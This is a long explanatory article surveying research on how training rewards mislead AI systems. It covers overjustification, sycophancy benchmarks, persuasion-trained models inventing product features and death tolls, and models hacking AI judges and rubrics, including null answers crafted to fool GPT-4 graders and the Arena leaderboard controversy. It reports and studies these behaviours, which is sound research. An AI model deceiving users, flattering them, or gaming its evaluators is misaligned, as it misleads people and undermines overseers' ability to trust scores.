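| What the program does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first package | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second and reports errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

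Now the program should stop, but to the evaluator, stopping looks like hiding a failure. Training instead favors an installation attempt that will probably fail, because reporting the failure openly shows that nothing was hidden. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimation but has a lower true value than the reference policy. Here underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0, and true value falls from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

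They prove that, in their model, if the same events always leave the same record, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the record depends only on what happened, so it leaves out programs that describe their own results to the evaluator, as chatbots do. Those descriptions would give the programs another way to influence the score.

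A designer who knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each record could try to correct for the blind spot. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations, including the two above. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. The corrected version failed in the example with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation there leaves the same record whether or not the program switched off its error messages, so the designer couldn't learn from any number of ratings how the evaluator would value the two cases separately.

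### Better-informed and later ratings

The more direct reply is to give evaluators better information. Wen and colleagues found some evidence that this works when they repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. They judged answers to questions against those that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and programs against the full set of tests. Accuracy improved this time, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training for approval. However, the question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because the reward covered only its choice of answer. A designer who wants good explanations still has to find a way to score them.

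Another option is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and that a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic. They propose simulating the outcome before asking for the rating. After the user makes a decision, a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation predicts the result, and the evaluator then rates the advice. Exaggeration can still affect what the user buys, but it can't improve the simulated outcome of that purchase.

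They tested the idea with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the buyer had to ask about them. A language model played the buyer and supplied the ratings for training. As one chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction scores rose while the real benefit to buyers became negative. It once told a buyer who needed an 8K television that two of the three were 8K, although none were. Another chatbot, trained on later ratings, told the buyer that none were.

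The researchers then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained in the two ways. Buyers rated the service once after the conversation and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. The researchers scored true benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
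|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that waiting helps when a purchase has a clear test of success. The method still depends on the simulator. If the simulator overrates a product, training on its predictions rewards the chatbot for recommending that product. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so the second rating could not penalise advice that talked someone out of a good purchase.

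Many conversations never produce an outcome that would correct the user. Someone given a false account of a historical event, or too much reassurance about a quarrel, may stay satisfied for years. On a general test of sycophancy, Liang and colleagues' method lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

Newer models resist some kinds of pressure better than older ones, but measurements from 2026 still show a lot of sycophancy. The amount depends heavily on the model and on how the user asks.

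Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to attract unwarranted agreement. The rate at which models accepted claims they should have questioned ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34.2% with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% with users who seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, and 7 points on average. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the rates don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

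Parikh put his questions about everyday choices to 106 models, including many released in the autumn of 2026. When he changed "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree more often and newer ones less often. Agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This apparent progress did not extend to other wordings, some of which made the same models agree more often. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed 30 points less often when the user added "right?", but 16 points more often when the user added "maybe?". The statement "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The apparent progress also depended on the choice of neutral question. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" for comparison,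 models of every generation resisted "right?", and newer ones did not reliably resist it more. His questions have no correct answers, and a "no" might mean disagreement or a refusal to choose, so the study measures sensitivity to wording more directly than it measures harm.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also suggests that a single score can mislead. It studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy that produced very similar text. A classifier could barely distinguish them by their words alone, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A fix for one kind might therefore leave the others in place.

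In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that six models agreed with users more when the users sounded more committed to a claim. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes increased sycophancy. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the measured effect close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. Parikh warns that models trained on phrases similar to those in a fixed test will no longer appear sycophantic on it, and recommends changing the test's wording with each new release.

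## Rewarding sales, votes and clicks

A company that sells through a chatbot may not care whether customers approve of its answers, as long as they buy. Similarly, campaigns count votes, and social networks count clicks and shares. These acts are easy to record, and a purchase is harder to fake than a thumbs-up. But people can act on a false belief as readily as on a true one. For example, the greeter filled the shop by falsely promising free goods.

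### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model read a product description from Amazon and wrote a pitch. In the other two tasks, it turned a candidate's biography into a campaign statement, or a news article into a social media post. The instructions told it to stay truthful. Training had three steps:

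1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 audience members with different biographies. Each comments on the two messages and picks one, without seeing the source.
3. The model learns to imitate the message that the majority picked.

This is *rejection fine-tuning*. A second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which may show it what worked in a pitch. Training reduces these quantities:

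rejection fine-tuning: −log P(winning message | source)

text feedback: −log P(winning message | source) − Σ log P(comment | source, both messages)

Both methods applied only mild pressure, with one pass through the training examples and two messages to choose from each time. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new sources per task. The audience chose between their messages, and GPT-4o checked each message against its source. These are the results for text feedback:

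| Task and model | Audience chose the trained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

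The paper's abstract is easy to misread. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means the simulated buyers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The rises in deception are relative increases from low starting rates. Only the social media figures come from one model trained with one method. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election figures combine Llama's gain in vote share with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

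The sales result is weak evidence that deception increased. Llama's increase was about three misleading pitches per thousand, but the rate detected for the untrained model varied by more than that between runs, from 1.76% to 2.54%. People checked each detector on only 20 messages, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would be as large as most of the rates in the table.

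Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The rise in falsehood depended more on who was in the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more often, but the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, and the rise on social media shrank from 71% to 9%. Misleading sales pitches still increased by 18%. The study therefore shows that competing for an audience can make a model less truthful, but not by how much in a real market.

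### Why false claims earn the reward

The reward in these experiments depends only on what the audience chooses. If a true sentence and a false one each sell the coat to 30 customers in 100, they earn the same reward, and training favours neither. But a model can fit a sentence to whatever the customer wants to hear more easily if the sentence doesn't have to be true, so a wider search for persuasive sentences will tend to find more false ones.

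Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured this with real listeners. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model and rated their agreement with a policy before and after on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open Llama models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 percentage points but did not make them measurably more persuasive.

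Accuracy fell further when the researchers combined everything that increased persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

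The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was correlated mainly with the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

Commercial models can now out-persuade skilled people without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models simply instructed to argue with facts shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser. The models' advantage came largely from writing faster and at greater length. A model limited to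 human writing speed and message length only tied with the debaters, who had by then received coaching.

The listeners could barely tell which persuaders were less accurate. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of the persuasion wore off, with the models' effect on opinion falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a seller only needs the effect to last until the customer has paid.

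### Penalising falsehood

The obvious fix is to subtract points from the reward whenever a checker finds a false claim. The table below uses invented figures to apply this to selling a coat that keeps out only light rain. A sale earns 1 point, and a detected false claim subtracts 0.5.

| What the greeter says | Chance of a sale | Chance of a penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It keeps out light rain, but not a storm" | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
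| "It is waterproof" | 60% | 90% | 0.15 |
| "The maker also supplies trawler crews" | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, the lie would have scored highest. The penalty lowers its score below that of the honest answer, so the third sentence now scores highest. That sentence is true, but many customers who hear it will believe that the coat can withstand a storm. Training therefore shifts toward a misleading statement that the checker has no reason to flag.

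Wei, Desai and colleagues tried a broader penalty in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). Their models played prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court and had to persuade a juror, played by another model, using only the listed evidence. When the reward was only the change in the juror's belief, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six against a stubborn juror. Sound logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventions.

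The researchers then listed 11 forbidden tactics, including false information, misrepresentation of real evidence and threats. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the new reward was:

reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics detected

Forbidden tactics fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one, and by 72% and 60% when the models first imitated clean examples from a stronger model. But without those examples, the models' ability to change the juror's mind grew by only about a quarter, compared with three-quarters or more in training without the penalty. The penalty also reduced coercion much more than distortion. It counted each tactic only once per case, so six inventions drew the same penalty as one. The same auditing model set the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement may have come from tactics worded in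 ways it failed to recognise.

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor models to identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but still rewarded them only for changing the juror's belief. The models used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Models can also mislead without inventing anything. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. They asked for a neutral summary, then for one written on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome. When writing for the institution, the models still included nearly 99% of the facts on both sides. But all 12 worded them more favourably, for instance describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11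 percentage points more often.

A test for false or missing facts would find almost nothing wrong with these summaries. The models had only been told about a goal, not trained on it, so training them on sales could well push them further in the same direction. The effect was close to zero for most models in legal scenarios and strongest in media, workplace and financial ones, so it may depend partly on the conventions of each kind of writing. A designer could also penalise misleading impressions, but would need a way to measure what a listener is likely to infer.

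### When honesty pays

Customers can punish a liar without a fact-checker by shopping elsewhere, and courts can add damages. A seller who cares only about profit should then be honest if

chance that the buyer finds out × profit lost as a result > extra profit from the lie

Suppose a false claim earns a shop an extra £30 from each buyer, and half of the buyers find out. Honesty is more profitable if each discovery costs the shop more than £60 in lost custom, refunds or damages. A loss that large is plausible for a shop with regular customers, but less so for one that sells to passing tourists.

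Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The researchers then gave each seller a reputation that affected its sales and fell according to this rule:

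loss of reputation = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if complaints are below τ

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with no reputation.

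The models invented far fewer features once doing so lost them sales, but only when a note after each fall in reputation reminded them to reconsider what might have caused it. Describing the rule in advance did not prompt the same reconsideration. People usually notice why they are losing customers, so a reputation system designed for them may need such reminders added to work on a language model.

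Reputation also does less to keep sellers honest when they are about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave. In the paper's own simulation, AI sellers exploited a system that relied on ratings alone. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer, minus a fee, if the claim proved false.

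For example, suppose a good coat costs £60 to make, a poor one costs £20, and both sell for £100 as "high quality". The honest seller makes £40 and the liar £80. If sellers must put down a £70 deposit, lying is less profitable than honesty when more than 57% of cheated buyers claim against it. Deposits work best for statements that buyers can check and that are clearly true or false. A seller could still put a deposit on the statement about trawler crews and lose nothing.

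A bad reputation must also stay with the person who earned it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), another simulated market, a single seller used easily created new identities to flood the market with fraudulent listings. Without lasting consequences, competition can reward dishonesty even when nobody retrains the models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. They began misrepresenting their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

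These conditions are harder to meet outside shopping. A voter may wait years for the next election and cannot easily tell which promise caused a bad result. Someone who shares a post with a false death toll may never learn of the mistake, and much of the harm falls on other people. El and Zou argue that companies pay for such harm only when a court finds them liable. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when they tried to train a commercial model through it, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

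Even when dishonesty hurts a company, its model learns to avoid it only if the loss affects the model's training. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems lack the concern for reputation that people have. In El and Zou's experiment, the reward was settled as soon as the audience made its choice. A company that trains its chatbot this way may face refunds and lawsuits months later, but the chatbot will keep making the claims that led to them unless the company includes those losses in the reward.

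## Rewarding an AI judge's score, and competing on leaderboards

El and Zou could run thousands of sales contests because a language model played the buyers. AI laboratories also use language models in place of people when they train and test their models. An *AI judge*, a language model asked to score another model's answers, now gives many of the scores that people used to give.

### How a judge gives a reward

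People use AI judges instead of human raters mainly because they are cheaper and faster. Zheng, Pang and colleagues note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a new model can take weeks or months to collect enough human votes for a reliable ranking. They also cite a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single human rater did (65.7%). But GPT-4's mistakes were more systematic than those of the human raters, which varied more from person to person. This is a drawback in training because a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge always makes.

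In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives an instruction, a question and an answer, and returns a yes or no, or a mark out of ten. For more detail, a developer can add a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question, each with a weight. The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

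reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

where the weights of bad criteria count as positive numbers.

Suppose a customer asks the greeter whether the coat will do for a sailing trip. The rubric gives 3 points for saying that it keeps out light rain, 5 for warning that it leaks in a storm, 2 for suggesting a better coat, and 4 for not inventing any features. If the greeter mentions light rain and a better coat but not the storm, and invents nothing, he scores (3 + 2 + 4) ÷ 14, or 0.64. If the judge mistakes the suggestion of a better coat for a warning about storms, the greeter scores the full 1.0.

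### High marks for empty answers

A judge has to read the answer it is marking, so the answer can interfere with the marking. Zheng and colleagues tested this with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers then wrote a constant answer to confuse GPT-4 about which texts it was comparing, and refined it by automated trial and error without using the test questions.

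| Test | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A filter for improbable text failed to catch an earlier version of the answer, which had a 76.8% win rate on the first test. Hiding the exact wording of the judge's instructions did not help much either. With a smaller model as the judge, an answer refined on reworded instructions still had a 92.1% win rate under the real instructions.

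Zheng and colleagues cheated deliberately, but a model can learn to exploit similar weaknesses during ordinary training. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reasoning problems using an AI judge. The judge had the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained a solution, but the judge kept approving them.

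The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on several judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Larger judges were not reliably safer. In one family, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and gave fairly few false approvals, while those with 32 and 72 billion approved more near-empty answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the largest model's false approval rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised a smaller model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

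The repair that worked was to train the judge further. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, cut each off after its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the empty answers only 0.1% of the time, and its verdicts still matched people's as well as GPT-4o's did. This protects against one family of tricks, which the researchers had to discover before they could train against it.

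### Rubrics under pressure

Splitting quality into many criteria should make gaming harder, because a near-empty answer should fail most of them. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge or a strong one, and had three leading models from different companies check the judge's marks. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three checkers rejected.

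| Judge used in training | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, more than a third of the new credit was undeserved at the first check, so the rubric did little to delay the problem. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit for half-met criteria, claims the answer only implied, and claims that were merely on the right topic.

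The rubric also left out some aspects of quality. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges rating overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so padding an answer could raise its score, as it did when developers rewarded recall without precision.

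*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger loss in medical consultations. Training on the summed criteria raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two other model families, shown the answers without any rubric, preferred the untrained model. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller decline. A laboratory that checks its model with such a judge may therefore underestimate the damage.

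Some models simply assert that their answers meet the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge can give such answers high scores, and addresses this by making the judge quote the text that supports each mark. Rewording the criteria may help less. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), refining a rubric for code quality four times did not bring the judge closer to expert opinion. The only gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score.

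### When the judge is weaker than the model

Developers often want to train a model that is better than any available judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) argue that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this gap in ability matters more than the judge's quality. He trained two small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a judge approved their solutions without seeing the correct answer.

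With a judge of 1 billion parameters, the judge's approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 62% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the judge that was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, approval rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Rewarding correct answers directly also left the model's accuracy about the same, so using the best judge did no harm.

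Across 12 pairings, the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the smaller the share of wrong answers that eventually fooled it. A large lead over the trained model protected a judge less than the gap theory predicts. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it was fooled no sooner than a judge of the model's own size. But it could solve the problems about as well as the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the model they score. Twelve pairings of small models are also too few to determine whether a judge's accuracy or its lead over the model explains the results.

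Better judges can also hide the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary judges with ones trained to reason before scoring. Models trained with the reasoning judges learned to write misleading answers that scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge and also fooled the judge in Arena-Hard, a widely used test.

### The leaderboard of human votes

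A company can avoid the quirks of AI judges by competing for human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A high rank is good publicity. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year.

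*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The best of several scores is probably partly due to luck, so publishing only that one exaggerates a model's quality. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the highest score exploits that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% margins and the errors follow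 a bell curve, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

More votes shrink this advantage. Arena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as fresh votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of roughly 51.6%, compared with 50% for equally rated models. Arena also objected that a simulation in the paper, which suggested a gain of about 100 points, used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. The objection is fair, and the paper is also inconsistent, giving the gain as 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

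Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of tailoring a model to the voters. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because they found it no better than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta had released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the public version and tightened their rules.

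Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result does not measure a gain on the leaderboard. On the broader complaint, The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that helping models fit the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". That is true only to the extent that voters prefer answers that serve them well, and Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with users' invalid claims about morals and relationships.

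Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several private versions. If a company has tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that publishes a score early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the company doesn't. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena publish every private score and strictly limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

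### What Manheim's strategies cost

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) suggests ways to design measures that are harder to game. Four of them apply directly to judges and leaderboards.

One remedy is to keep the measure secret. Manheim expects secrecy to become less effective as people collect rewards and work out what earned them, so he recommends using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions. A model in training receives rewards many thousands of times, so the secret may not last long. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser found that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords, although nothing in its records indicated this. Secrecy also makes a measure harder for outsiders to check. Singh and colleagues had to infer the private testing on Arena from samples of its contests.

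Randomisation leaves people unsure which criteria will count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this to training by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step. Manheim worries mainly that people will find such a measure unfair and that random weights fit the goal less well. A model won't find it unfair, but uncertainty also won't discourage it from exploiting the criteria, as it might a person, because training raises the model's average reward. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and the judge uses two at random. An answer that earns undeserved credit for three of the four scores 0.75 on average, the same as with the full rubric. Randomisation may slow the discovery of such tricks, but it doesn't reduce their average reward.

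*EvoRubrics* (2026) averages each answer's score over several independently generated rubrics. Using several measures has the same limit as using an ensemble of reward models, which fails where every member makes the same mistake. Manheim's example is that testing more school subjects does not stop pupils who cheat on every test. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges also made matching mistakes. Adding measures takes more resources and work, too. The three checkers in that experiment required too many resources to use throughout training, and the designer has to examine each new measure for loopholes.

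Choosing the criteria afterwards gives the strongest protection in these cases. Judges without a rubric noticed the decline that the rubric scores had not shown, and Arena's visitors write new questions after a company has finished its model. Manheim warns that this approach causes delay and raises the suspicion that whoever picks the criteria will favour a result they already wanted. He suggests announcing the procedure in advance and having an outsider choose the criteria. The delay is the harder problem in training, where the model needs a score for every answer immediately. A company can use criteria chosen later only to decide whether to release the finished model. If it responds to a bad result by training ten more versions and releasing the one that passes, it has started optimising for those criteria too.

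## Treating words as evidence of what the speaker wants

Secrecy, random weights and late-chosen criteria all change the measure. Another proposal keeps an imperfect measure but changes how the system interprets it. People who receive an instruction usually work out what the speaker wants and act on that. A system could likewise treat its instructions, and even its reward function, as evidence about the true objective. LaCroix (2022) goes further in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* and argues that robust alignment with human values requires linguistic communication.

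### What is said and what is meant

*Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies people who do what a speaker says but not what the speaker wants. Its senior author once told a child, "It's time to put the tablet down." The child put the tablet down on the table and kept watching the film.

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, which is the distinction the child exploited. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has implied more than was said, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice called this an implicature. Listeners can work it out because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice means making a contribution that suits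 the purpose of the conversation. They expect the contribution to be true, relevant, clear and about as informative as necessary.

A dishonest speaker can exploit these expectations. When the greeter mentions that the coat's maker also supplies trawler crews, the customer assumes the remark is relevant and concludes that the coat can withstand a storm.

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of how a listener gets from the words to the wish. Suppose that 95% of the time a parent in this situation wants the child to stop watching, and 5% of the time only wants the tablet on the table. A parent with the first wish would use this sentence 40% of the time, since there are many other ways to express it. A parent with the second would use it 80% of the time. Then

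P(stop watching | sentence) = (0.95 × 0.4) ÷ (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.38 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.90

The words fit the literal wish twice as well, but parents so rarely have that wish that the child can still be 90% sure the film is over.

### Reading a reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same reasoning to reward functions. In their main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through. Their robot assumes that

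chance of writing this reward function ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the situations the designer had in mind)

where β describes how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true objective. On a map without lava, a function that ignores lava and one that penalises it lead to the same route. The engineer's choice of the first is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot remains uncertain and takes the route that does best in the worst case.

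We can interpret the shop owner's pay rule in the same way. She chose it with an honest greeter in mind, when door openings and people served rose together, so the rule fits either goal. The table uses the shop's earlier figures and adds a greeter who spends more time helping people inside, averaging 18 openings and 17 people served per hour. Changes are relative to honest greeting.

| What the greeter does | If she wants openings | If she wants people served | Worse of the two |
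|---|---|---|---|
| Greets passers-by honestly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Promises free goods | +200% | −67% | −67% |
| Walks in and out | +1,400% | −100% | −100% |
| Helps people inside | −10% | +13% | −10% |

A cautious greeter program would keep greeting people honestly, without anyone having to forbid each trick. But it would also refuse to help people inside, even though the owner would have liked that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this drawback, noting that a robot that avoids unforeseen lava will also avoid an unforeseen pot of gold. They expected letting the robot ask the designer further questions to be an important part of the solution.

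In their simulations, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the types the engineer knew about. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the cautious one because the possible goals were harder to infer from the classifier's output.

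### Advice about mushrooms

Most people can't write a reward function, but they can give advice, so Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) extended the method to simple messages in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. They imagined a guide who knows which mushrooms are good and a visitor who doesn't. A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch contains three of the nine possible kinds, and the visitor picks one.

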